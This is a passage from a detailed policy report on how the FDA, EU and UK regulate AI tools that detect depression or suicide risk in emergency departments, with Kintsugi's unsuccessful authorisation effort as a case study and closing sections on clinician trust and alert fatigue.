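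The table applies the criteria to three products. The FDA has commented directly on software much like the first product, and it lists patient summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion. The other entries are inferences from the FDA's examples.

| Criterion | Voice-based depression detector at triage | 30-day suicide risk model using records | Language model that summarises notes |
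|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Probably fails | Passes, unless it uses continuous monitoring | Passes |
| 2. Medical information | Probably fails | Passes if the inputs have accepted relevance | Passes |
| 3. Recommendations | Fails if it labels the patient depressed | Fails, but the FDA may not enforce | Passes if it only summarises |
| 4. Clinician can check the basis | Probably fails | Depends on the decision and the explanation | Depends on the time available and access to the notes |

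The voice detector doesn't qualify for enforcement discretion because it doesn't meet all three of the other criteria. Its developer would probably need FDA authorisation, perhaps through a De Novo request, the route for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device.

### Whether recorded speech is a signal

The guidance describes a signal acquisition system as one that takes measurements for a medical purpose from inside the body, attached to it or outside it. A *pattern* is a series of repeated measurements. Hourly readings of oxygen level and heart rate count as a pattern, but routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally don't.

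A microphone on a triage desk fits this description fairly well, because it is an ordinary object that would be used for a medical purpose, and a digital recording consists of thousands of sound measurements per second. The guidance's examples of devices include software that analyses the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences to diagnose bronchitis or a sinus infection.

The agency was more specific at an online town hall in March 2026. The transcript, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), includes a question about software that analyses voice characteristics in a short recording and makes recommendations about mental health conditions. The question specified that a peer-reviewed study had validated the recommendations. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, answered that the software would "likely" fail the first two criteria. Software backed by good evidence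 can therefore still be a device, although the evidence helps the developer get it authorised.

A developer might object that a nurse hears the same voice and can write "speaks slowly, flat tone" in the notes, which software could then use as medical information. Similarly, under the guidance, software may work from a radiologist's written findings but fails the first criterion if it analyses the scan itself. With both the nurse's note and the radiologist's findings, a clinician has interpreted the raw data before the software uses it.

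Transcripts are harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' model scores the words a patient says but not how they sound. If a nurse typed those words, there would be a good case that the model meets the first criterion. If the product recorded the patient and made its own transcript, the FDA could say that the product had processed a signal to make it.

Even a typed transcript might not satisfy the second criterion, which requires accepted sources to support an input's relevance to care. A patient's statement that she wants to die clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether the frequency of certain three-word phrases does. The FDA treats a cardiovascular risk model as a device if it adds genetic data whose relevance has not been established, and a developer of a language model for suicide risk could face the same objection. The law firm Covington notes that the guidance does not address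 tools that rely on novel data sources.

Video is easier to classify because the guidance counts an image as medical if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. So a camera-based depression detector would almost certainly fail the first criterion. Typed messages, like those that Cerebral's crisis detector analysed, contain neither images nor sound.

### Decisions with no time to check

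A records model usually avoids the signal problem, so its status depends mainly on the fourth criterion. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency also expects urgency to worsen *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion.

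The guidance illustrates this with two versions of a heart model. The first predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and the FDA intends to use enforcement discretion for it. The second is the same except that it predicts events in the next 24 hours, and it remains under FDA oversight. Deoras explained at the FDA town hall that the second leaves too little time to consider the basis of the prediction, but added that not every prediction about the next 24 hours necessarily fails.

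The FDA has not applied this contrast to suicide risk, so applying it here is an inference. A 30-day model looks closer to the long-term heart model, since 30 days is much longer than 24 hours. But the criterion concerns how soon the clinician must decide as well as when the harm may occur. If the woman with abdominal pain is about to leave, staff have to decide tonight whether to let her go, even if the model predicts risk over the next month.

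Other examples in the guidance support this reading. The FDA would use discretion for software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but not for acute back pain that may need immediate treatment. It would also use discretion for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning before the operation. The FDA would still oversee software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide an immediate escalation of care, and software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis. A pop-up alerting a triage nurse that a patient is at high risk of suicide and needs constant observation would be a lot like that alarm.

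The same 30-day model could have a better case for exemption if the hospital used it to produce a list each morning of discharged patients for a clinician to review before phoning them. The clinician would have time to read each record and disagree with the score. A prompt to ask the ASQ questions before discharge falls somewhere between the list and the pop-up. The guidance's examples of exempt functions include preventive care reminders based on practice guidelines, and software that uses records to recommend assessments before discharge, such as a pain assessment. A suicide screen is also an assessment, but a prompt triggered by a statistical score is harder to check than one triggered by a guideline.

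Deoras said that use in acute care does not by itself necessarily make predictive or screening software a medical device. Similarly, he said alerts may qualify for the exemption if they meet all four criteria and leave enough time to consider the recommendation.

The clinician needs information to review as well as time, so a score alone would probably fail the criterion. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its method, the data behind that method and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. For the woman with abdominal pain, it might list her earlier visits and prescriptions and state that records from other hospitals were unavailable.

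Two examples in the guidance show how demanding this requirement is. In the first, a model trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is a device partly because it does not show which variables influenced its recommendations. In the second, software ranks treatments for depression using published clinical studies. It is a device because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient, even though the decision is not urgent and the clinician can see which facts from the patient's record the software considered.

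### An undefined limit

The guidance never defines "time-critical". Covington points out that the 2022 version didn't either, and that the 2026 revision mainly moved the idea from the third criterion to the fourth. Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear how far ahead a model must predict to benefit from enforcement discretion. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives "within 24 hours" as an example of a recommendation that needs an immediate response. Deoras's later answer means developers can't treat 24 hours as a firm limit.

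Cooley also objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. Even if the FDA is right about the danger, the lack of a definition is a problem for suicide risk models. A doctor may have four hours to decide whether to discharge a patient but two minutes to read a flag, and the guidance doesn't make clear which period counts.

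A developer unsure whether its product counts as a medical device can ask the FDA through a 513(g) request, a formal request for information about a product's status, or through a Q-Submission, which seeks feedback on how the criteria apply. If a developer claims its product is exempt, a hospital considering it should ask for any written reply from the FDA and check that the reply covers the planned use. If there is none, the developer should at least be able to explain in writing how the product meets each criterion.

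### When a summary becomes a risk assessment

A language model that condenses 12 pages of notes into one has the best case for exemption, because the notes are medical information and the FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion. Covington cautions that the FDA's view of the full range of documentation tools is still unclear, and that the guidance does not directly address how products that use AI could meet the criteria.

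The software could still fail the fourth criterion. Deoras said at the FDA town hall that software using a large language model may meet it if a clinician can sufficiently review the basis for the recommendations. Linking each sentence of the summary to the original note would help a doctor catch errors in what the summary includes, but not omissions. If a nurse wrote three months ago that the woman had talked about being better off dead, and the summary left this out, the doctor would have to read the notes to find it.

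The software's function can also change easily. If somebody adds "state whether this patient is at risk of suicide" to the model's instructions, the summariser now gives a specific assessment as well. If the doctor needs that assessment before an imminent discharge, the product may fail the fourth criterion as well. Older software would have needed a new model for a change like this, but now a hospital employee could make it in a minute without realising that it might have legal consequences.

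### The EU's device regulation and AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Software is generally a device if its developer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prediction or prognosis. A depression detector or a suicide risk model would normally qualify. A summariser might not if it only retrieves and rearranges existing information.

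Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Since wrongly sending a suicidal patient home could lead to the patient's death, a strict reading might put software that informs discharge decisions in class III. A developer whose software only prompts a nurse to ask four questions could argue for a lower class.

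Devices in these three classes need approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Only some class I devices are exempt, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The firm adds that proposed changes to the classification rules could alter which software needs approval.

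The AI Act adds a second set of obligations for *high-risk* systems, including requirements for data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include the example of a system that prioritises patients in an ED without making a clinical assessment. Another example is a chatbot that judges the urgency of contacts with emergency mental health services.

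A distress classifier that moved patients up the queue would fit the first example. A model that only prompted the nurse to ask about suicide, without affecting the patient's priority, might fall outside the triage category but could still be high-risk as a medical device.

Human review does not change the software's classification. Osborne Clarke describes it as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, not a way to avoid that classification. Under US law, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review the software's reasoning is part of what can exempt it.

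An exception covers systems on the Annex III list that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The European Commission's *Essential Services* applies it to software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, if the official reviews the relevant information. The exception could cover a summariser for triage notes on similar grounds. A suicide risk score probably would not qualify, because the exception never covers systems that profile individuals, and such a score uses personal data to evaluate one person's health.

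### Emotion recognition in the AI Act

Voice-based detectors may also be high-risk because the Act's list includes *emotion recognition*, which means inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as the voice or face. Sadness counts as an emotion, but physical states such as pain and fatigue do not. The European Commission also says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition.

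Depression is an illness, so a developer could argue that a depression detector falls outside this category. The argument would be weaker for software that reports sadness or tries to infer suicidal intent from a patient's voice. Even if the argument succeeded, it would probably not help much, because the list separately includes systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, such as health. The Commission's example is software that analyses how patients walk and assigns them to early or advanced stages of disease. A system that uses patients' voices to label them depressed seems to do much the same thing.

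A model that uses only diagnosis codes or typed text should avoid both categories, because its inputs are not biometric. Falling into either category does not by itself prohibit the software. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Act prohibits emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. An ED could therefore use emotion recognition on patients if it met the other requirements, but generally could not use it to monitor its nurses' moods.

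### Dates after the 2026 amendments

These high-risk obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Systems on the Annex III list, including those for triage and emotion recognition, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

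A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall under either date. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both routes at once, which would make the earlier date relevant. The draft's wording is less clear, because it classes triage systems that meet the conditions for regulated products as high-risk under that route, and those that are not medical devices as high-risk under the list. This reads more like a choice between the two routes. The developer of such a tool would be safer planning for the earlier date, December 2027.

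The guidelines may not settle the question soon. They are still a draft, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports no formal timetable for adopting them. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. But if a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. This could affect many public hospitals.

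The device industry wanted to meet the AI requirements through the device regulation alone. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says that industrial AI was exempted but medical devices were not. But the amendments let the Commission limit specific AI Act requirements where product laws already give equivalent protection, so some of the duplication may eventually disappear.

### The UK and Limbic Access

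Great Britain still uses device rules based on the older EU directives that the Medical Device Regulation replaced. Under these rules, some software that would need an outside check in the EU falls into class I, where the developer itself declares that the software complies. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has said it intends to put more software in higher classes.

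Under the MHRA's 2025 guidance on digital mental health tools, whether a tool is a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and on how much its software does. An app with general advice about sleep or stress, or a simple electronic copy of a leaflet, is unlikely to qualify. Software that uses a patient's answers to help diagnose a disorder or choose a treatment is much more likely to. A depression detector or suicide risk model for an emergency department would therefore very probably be a device.

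Limbic Access, a chatbot, shows that a mental health tool can get through this process. It is for people who refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for common problems such as anxiety and depression. The chatbot uses a person's typed answers to suggest which problems they may have, and the service receives this information before a clinician assesses them. In 2023 it was certified as a class IIa device, a class that requires an outside body's approval in the UK as well.

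The software's task is much easier than that of an emergency department tool. Like Cerebral's detector, it reads typed text from people who are already asking for help. The clinician can read the information before the assessment and correct the software's suggestion by talking to the patient. No one has to decide within minutes whether the person can safely go home.

The certificate covers only that intended use, so an ED could not rely on it when using the same chatbot to decide which suicidal patients to see first.

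### Models a hospital builds for itself

Many risk models come from health systems instead of companies. Vanderbilt developed its own, and the Catalan project is designing one for public EDs. Building a model internally can reduce the legal burden, but how much depends on the country.

In the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, not on who wrote it. The rules exempt licensed practitioners from some of the obligations manufacturers have when the practitioners make a device solely for their own practice. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a large hospital group whose data scientists build a model and run it on every patient. Hospitals run many of their own prediction models without FDA authorisation. A hospital that started selling its model would have a much weaker argument for running it without authorisation.

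The EU has an explicit exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The hospital does not need a notified body, but it must meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, have a suitable quality management system and publish a declaration about the device. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, so a good commercial model could make an internal one harder to justify. The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity, which could be a problem for a regional project like the Catalan one if the participating hospitals are legally separate.

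The AI Act's obligations for triage systems still apply under the exemption. The European Commission says that a system for a listed triage use is still high-risk under Annex III if the route for regulated products does not apply. A hospital that builds such a system and puts it into service under its own name takes on the developer's duties. Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation may also take on these duties if it changes the purpose of a system it bought, for example if a hospital prompts a summariser to assess suicide risk.

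In Great Britain, the device rules generally do not apply to software that a hospital makes and uses within the same legal entity. NHS hospitals in England still have to follow national standards for managing the clinical risks of health software.

These exemptions make it easier to start using a model, but they remove an outside check on its accuracy. A hospital that relies on an exemption has to test the model's accuracy itself, on its own patients and at the threshold it plans to use.

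## Getting a depression detector authorised

A company that wants to sell US hospitals a voice-based depression detector will probably need FDA authorisation first. Most AI devices get it through a *510(k)*, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. There seems to be no earlier depression detector to compare with, so the developer would have to file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category of device. Competitors can then file a 510(k) with the first product as their comparison, so they benefit from work the first company paid for.

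One company, Kintsugi, spent four years preparing a De Novo request for a depression detector. It closed in February 2026 without authorisation.

### Authorised tests for attention and autism

The FDA has authorised a few products that help clinicians assess mental health or developmental conditions. Gupta (2025), the official whose team reviews such products, gives four examples in the presentation *FDA Perspective*. TOVA and QbCheck are computerised tests for people who may have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They measure things like inattention and impulsivity, but do not indicate whether the patient has ADHD. Canvas Dx and EarliPoint do indicate whether a child may have autism. Canvas Dx uses scored video and answers to questions about behaviour, while EarliPoint tracks the child's eyes during short videos.

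Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page from the maker of a mental health app, reports that the FDA has cleared four psychiatric products since 2024. All four are treatments, and none detects depression. Moen also counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices as of 4 September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. That count doesn't rule out an older, non-generative depression classifier on the list.

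All four authorised products are prescription devices that give a clinician one more piece of information, and the two autism aids are only for children. A depression detector with a similarly narrow purpose would have a better chance of authorisation than one meant to diagnose depression on its own.

### What the developer has to supply

The application must first state the software's intended use, including what it detects, in whom, and who will use the result. The same model could be intended to help a psychiatrist assess depression in adults waiting for a consultation or to identify suicidal patients for a triage nurse, but these uses need different evidence.

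The developer then needs a *reference standard*, the method used to decide which study participants have the condition. Gupta calls this "clinical truth". For depression, the strongest practical choice is again a structured interview by a trained clinician, not a questionnaire. The interview can take an hour or more, which is hard to fit into an ED visit. If researchers postpone it for a week, some patients who were in distress at triage may have recovered, and the model will appear to have misclassified them.

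The clinical study has to match the intended use. According to Gupta, software that measures how severe symptoms are should give accurate results that stay stable when the measurement is repeated. For software that helps with a diagnosis, the FDA wants to understand how clinicians will combine the result with everything else they know. Gupta also mentions software that predicts whether a patient with major depression will injure themselves within a certain time. A developer could test a detector of current depression in a single session, but would have to follow patients for weeks or months to test a prediction of self-injury.

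If the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can attach *special controls*, conditions that the first device and all later ones of the same type must meet. For a mental health diagnostic, Gupta lists software validation and clinical testing before sale, plans for managing risks and monitoring performance after sale, and clear information for users about benefits and limits.

Finally, a developer that expects to retrain its model can include a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the future changes, how the developer will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Moen notes that the FDA's guidance on these plans became final in August 2025, while its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. A plan could cover retraining a voice model on recordings from noisier departments,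 but not turning a depression detector into a predictor of suicide attempts, because that would be a new intended use.

### Kintsugi's voice model

Kintsugi, founded in Berkeley in 2019, built software that analysed the sound of about 20 seconds of speech, but not the words, for signs of depression and anxiety. Axios' *New AI tools are helping doctors screen for mental health conditions* (2023) reports that the company developed it with data from 250,000 people who had recorded voice journals. It also reports that Limbic, whose chatbot uses typed answers, had considered analysing speech but decided against it, partly because people might not want to record such private thoughts.

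Kintsugi's software ran in the background of a telehealth or care-management call and prompted the clinician to ask further questions, according to founder Grace Chang's slides for an FDA meeting in November 2025, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*.

The company published its detector's accuracy in the *Annals of Family Medicine* in 2025. Failory's *4 years in limbo*, a newsletter article about the company's closure, reports about 71% sensitivity and 74% specificity. The study used PHQ-9 scores as its reference standard, so the company still needed a study with a stronger one.

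It had already run a pilot with 132 people in California, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*. Psychiatrists interviewed them using the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID-5), which follows the official diagnostic criteria. The researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers of people with and without depression or anxiety. The model analysed audio from these interviews, so, as in DAIC-WOZ, its input was speech from people answering questions about their mental health.

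The main, or *pivotal*, study was larger. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* gives a target of up to 1,000 English-speaking adults, whom clinicians would also assess with the SCID-5. According to BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, the device was intended to screen patients aged 22 and older for voice signals of a current moderate to severe depressive episode. Only care providers licensed to screen for depression could use it, in places where this screening is done, and it was not to replace any part of their usual assessment.

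An ED that screens for depression might seem to fit that wording, but the study population was very different from an ED's.

| | Kintsugi's pivotal study | ED triage |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Remote, on the participant's own phone or computer | A noisy bay or desk |
| Language | English only | Whatever the patient speaks |
| Other illness | No history of stroke, brain injury or dementia, and no voice disorder | Any of these, as well as pain or alcohol |
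| Recording | Everyone had agreed to it | Some patients refuse or cannot speak |

The exclusions make sense for a first study, because a stroke or a damaged larynx can change the voice for reasons unrelated to mood. But they leave out many of the patients for whom an ED would most need to know how accurate the model is. Chang's slides also call the software "language-agnostic", which a study of English speakers couldn't have shown.

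### The accuracy it needed

Kintsugi had four one-hour *pre-submission* meetings with the FDA before filing, one each year from 2022 to 2025. According to Chang's slides, the first two covered the De Novo route, the reference standard, the intended use and the study design. The third, in 2024, covered the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. The fourth covered further studies of whether the result was useful and repeatable, and whether clinicians could use it correctly.

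Another slide lists a lower bound of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, with 95% confidence. If this was the target, the observed results had to be higher than 75%, because the bottom of the confidence interval had to reach that figure. The slide also gives an "indeterminate rate" of 35%, meaning that the model would return no result for about a third of people. If 300 of the 1,000 participants were depressed and the model gave a result for 65% of each group, it would have needed an observed sensitivity of about 81% and a specificity of about 79%, well above the published figures.

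Withholding uncertain results makes such a target easier to reach, but it causes missed cases, as failed recordings do. If the model gave no result for 35% of depressed patients and had a sensitivity of 75% on the rest, it would detect just under half of all depressed patients.

Chang argues that this would still be a large improvement, because US clinicians screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits. The comparison is a bit unfair to questionnaires, because the 4% reflects how seldom clinicians use them, not how well they work. A clinic could also buy a voice tool and seldom use it.

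The same slide lists a kappa of only 0.28 next to the SCID-5. This matches the agreement between clinicians who separately diagnosed major depression in the DSM-5 field trials, so Chang probably means that no model can agree closely with a diagnosis on which clinicians disagree. That is a problem for anyone developing a depression detector, but the clinicians in those trials interviewed patients in their usual way, and researchers use structured interviews like the SCID-5 partly to get better agreement.

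### No request, and no refusal

Kintsugi announced its closure on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory. Chang puts the total spent at $30 million in her farewell letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*. Failory reports that more than $16 million of this went on FDA work, and that finishing that work required another $1 million to $4 million. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* also reports that federal government shutdowns caused delays and that the company turned down financing offers.

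Accounts differ on whether Kintsugi ever filed its De Novo request. Chang's November 2025 slides refer to a pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission", as if it already existed. But FDA's minutes of the same meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), call the submission "upcoming". Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi never got to file.

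The minutes are the best evidence for November, since the committee's chair approved them. Kintsugi is unlikely to have filed in the next three months, when it was running out of money and still had work to pay for. A 2026 copy of the registry entry listed the pivotal study as still enrolling, although the entry may have been out of date. The company therefore almost certainly never filed, in which case the FDA cannot have refused its request. Hart writes in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* that Kintsugi closed after "failing to secure FDA clearance", which is accurate but easy to read as a rejection. Chang's letter says that the company "navigated" the De Novo path, which could give the opposite impression.

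Kintsugi released its depression models and research for anyone to use, so a hospital can download the models and test them on its own recordings. A company that built a product on them would still have to satisfy the FDA.

### Whether the FDA asked for too much

The complaint about speed is fair. Four hours of formal meetings in four years is very little for a company that has to pay engineers throughout. A developer can also build several versions of a voice model in that time, and by the end may want to replace the one being studied.

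Innolitics adds that a study before sale can't detect every problem. A model may fail on patients unlike those in the study, or become less accurate as the patient population and staff practices change. Monitoring after sale can catch both problems, and usually costs less. The consultancy proposes a small study before authorisation and much more data collection afterwards. It also points out that delay does harm, because some people with depression go undetected while a useful tool is under review. Companies that call similar products "wellness" apps, or add a disclaimer about diagnosis, can offer them to patients without any clinical evidence.

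This argument depends on the tool being useful, which the study is meant to test. Gupta's list of risks includes wrong diagnoses, unsuitable treatment and "missed or delayed identification of a crisis situation". Software can cause these through its own errors or because clinicians rely on it too much. If a low score reassures the nurse, the woman with abdominal pain may go home without anyone asking her about suicide.

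Innolitics also explains that the FDA is reluctant to wait until after authorisation for data because a company has much less reason to pay for another study once it can sell its product. At the November meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that developers should have to address changes in a model's performance before authorisation.

Depression models often fail on new groups of people, so asking for a structured interview and a study in the right population doesn't seem excessive. A developer could meet those demands sooner if the FDA answered the developer's questions in weeks instead of at the next annual meeting. Much of what Chang asked for was similar help, including more FDA staff time and earlier coordination with Medicare on payment.

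Authorisation might not have saved the company. Innolitics gives the example of Pear Therapeutics, which had three authorised products for addiction and insomnia. Pear reported $12.7 million in revenue against $136 million in expenses, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Better Therapeutics dismissed all its staff eight months after the FDA authorised its diabetes app. Insurers want evidence that a product improves care or saves money in ordinary use, and a study done for the FDA may not provide that evidence. An ED deciding whether to buy a depression detector would probably want the same evidence.

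### The advisory committee's advice

Chang spoke at a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts whose advice is not binding. The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical therapy app built on a large language model, first as a prescription treatment for adults with major depression, and then as a product sold without a prescription. One version would both diagnose and treat depression without a clinician.

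The committee thought that version was much riskier. According to the FDA minutes, diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and members did not think AI could do these things reliably. AI systems have improved a great deal since November 2025, but a developer would still have to demonstrate these abilities. The committee wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way for the software to stop or call for help when it was uncertain or the risk was high.

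An ED tool that only advises a clinician would not need all of this, but some of the committee's other advice would affect it more. For the prescription app, members wanted studies to exclude as few people as possible and to report how often the software missed a safety problem. An ED study that followed this advice would have to include patients who are intoxicated, in pain or recovering from a head injury, and would probably report lower accuracy than a study designed like Kintsugi's. Members also wanted monitoring for "scope creep", such as a hospital starting to use a depression score to decide who needs constant observation.

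For patients up to 21, the committee wanted large separate trials and continuous clinician oversight of a prescribed treatment. A developer could not assume that a study in adults would cover use in a paediatric ED.

### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The agency asked the public how to assess the devices' risks, what to test before sale and how to monitor them afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. In its comment, ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, called for manufacturers to be accountable for their products and supported change control plans, according to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026).

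The paper is a request for comments and changes no rules. Any rules that follow may not apply to a voice model that outputs only a score, because such a model does not generate content. They would matter more for a language model that interviews a patient and writes an assessment. Its answers to the same input can vary, and a supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. Clear rules on how to test each new version would make it easier to keep such a tool authorised.

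Moen reports that the FDA plans more specific guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, but the document has no publication date and its title mentions only treatments.

### A pilot that allows use before authorisation

Through a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA lets a few devices reach patients before it has authorised them. The pilot's founding notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), lets a manufacturer ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale. In return, the manufacturer must collect data on how the device performs in practice and share them with the FDA. The agency expects the manufacturer to apply for authorisation later, but taking part doesn't guarantee that it will be granted.

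TEMPO is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards providers for improving the health of people with chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* lists TEMPO's four participants as of 21 August 2026. SonderMind has an app for people with moderate depression or anxiety who are already in treatment, and Limbic has an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. The other two work on blood pressure and blood sugar.

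Critics argue that the participants largely set their own safety limits, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). However, the FDA excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients, and Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* notes that providers must get enhanced consent from patients before using a TEMPO device.

It would be very hard to use the pilot for an ED depression detector. The pilot could in principle include a depression detector, since one of the four products is partly a screening aid for diabetes, but FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits it to devices used alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, in care that ACCESS is expected to cover. The woman with abdominal pain has no depression diagnosis and is not in a programme to manage one. A tool that influenced whether a suicidal patient went home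 would also have difficulty passing the test on serious risk.

A developer could use the pilot for a related product, such as software that monitors depression in patients after they leave hospital. The data might support a later application for that use, but the developer would still need a separate study in EDs.

### Checking a developer's claim

A hospital can look up an authorised device in the FDA's public databases. The developer should be able to give the submission number, which begins with "DEN" for a De Novo request or "K" for a 510(k). The hospital should then check that the listed use covers its patients, staff and setting.

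Developers sometimes mention dealings with the FDA that sound like authorisation but are not. Kintsugi had four pre-submission meetings. Woebot, a therapy chatbot, had a Breakthrough Device designation, which gives a promising product extra attention from the FDA during development. Woebot's maker closed the app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation.

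## Getting clinicians to act on the result

Even when a hospital has a lawful tool that gives results in time, a flag can't help the woman with abdominal pain unless a nurse or doctor reads it, decides it is worth their time, and asks her about suicide. Clinicians have good reasons to hesitate, and an alert designed to overcome their hesitation can lead them to follow the software when it is wrong.

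### Three things called trust

Developers often ask whether clinicians trust a model, which can mean believing its score, acting on it, or relying on it too much. These don't always go together. A nurse might believe a flag but do nothing because ten people are waiting, or doubt it but still ask the ASQ suicide-screening questions because they take 20 seconds.

Researchers use rating scales to measure clinicians' belief in a tool. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a 2023 experiment on depression care, psychiatrists rated the accuracy and usefulness of decision support and their confidence in using it, and they preferred human support to AI support. Action is easier to observe than belief, because a hospital can count how often someone questioned the patient after a flag and recorded the answers.

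Over-reliance is harder to measure because researchers have to know when the model was wrong. In experiments, they can make sure of this by adding errors deliberately. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict measure, which is how often clinicians abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured whether clinicians trusted a recommendation separately from whether they accepted it. They gave each of 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short written cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants rated the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on average on a seven-point trust scale, but they still accepted half of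 them and rejected about one in six of the correct ones.

The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not check their licences. Also, a real tool that was wrong more than half the time would soon be withdrawn. But participants learned after each case whether the advice had been right, and lost points for mistakes, so they had more feedback than most nurses get. A hospital that only surveyed its staff about trust could easily miss this gap between how staff describe their trust and how they act.

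### What clinicians want from a model

Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, ran ten focus groups at Massachusetts General Hospital in early 2020. Of the 40 participants, 24 worked in psychiatry and only five in emergency medicine. Department heads helped recruit them, so the groups may have attracted people already interested in the subject. Participants tried a mock-up that showed a patient's risk score, the main factors behind it and the chance of a suicide attempt within 90 days.

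The participating clinicians were dissatisfied with current methods of suicide assessment. About two-thirds commonly used a structured tool such as the PHQ-9, but comments that such tools were unhelpful, or worse than an ordinary interview, outnumbered favourable ones by 13 to five. Psychiatry and emergency clinicians were more likely than primary care doctors to call suicide assessment difficult or frustrating. Most reactions to using a model were positive, and participants particularly liked the idea of finding patients whom questionnaires miss.

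Liability was the most common worry and came up in all ten groups. Participants feared being held responsible if they sent home a flagged patient who then died. Seven groups mentioned *alert fatigue*, where people stop paying attention to alerts because they see so many. Just over half of participants said they already received too many alerts. Six groups expected more emergency evaluations and admissions in a system that was already short of beds. In seven groups, at least one participant thought using a model in the ED was promising, while in four, at least one saw little or no promise in it.

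Every group wanted to see the reasons for a patient's score, and nine wanted to see how the score had changed over time. A records model may show little change from week to week, because old diagnoses stay the same. Eight groups asked for a standard procedure for responding to a flag and documenting the response. Participants disagreed about whether the tool should recommend specific treatments.

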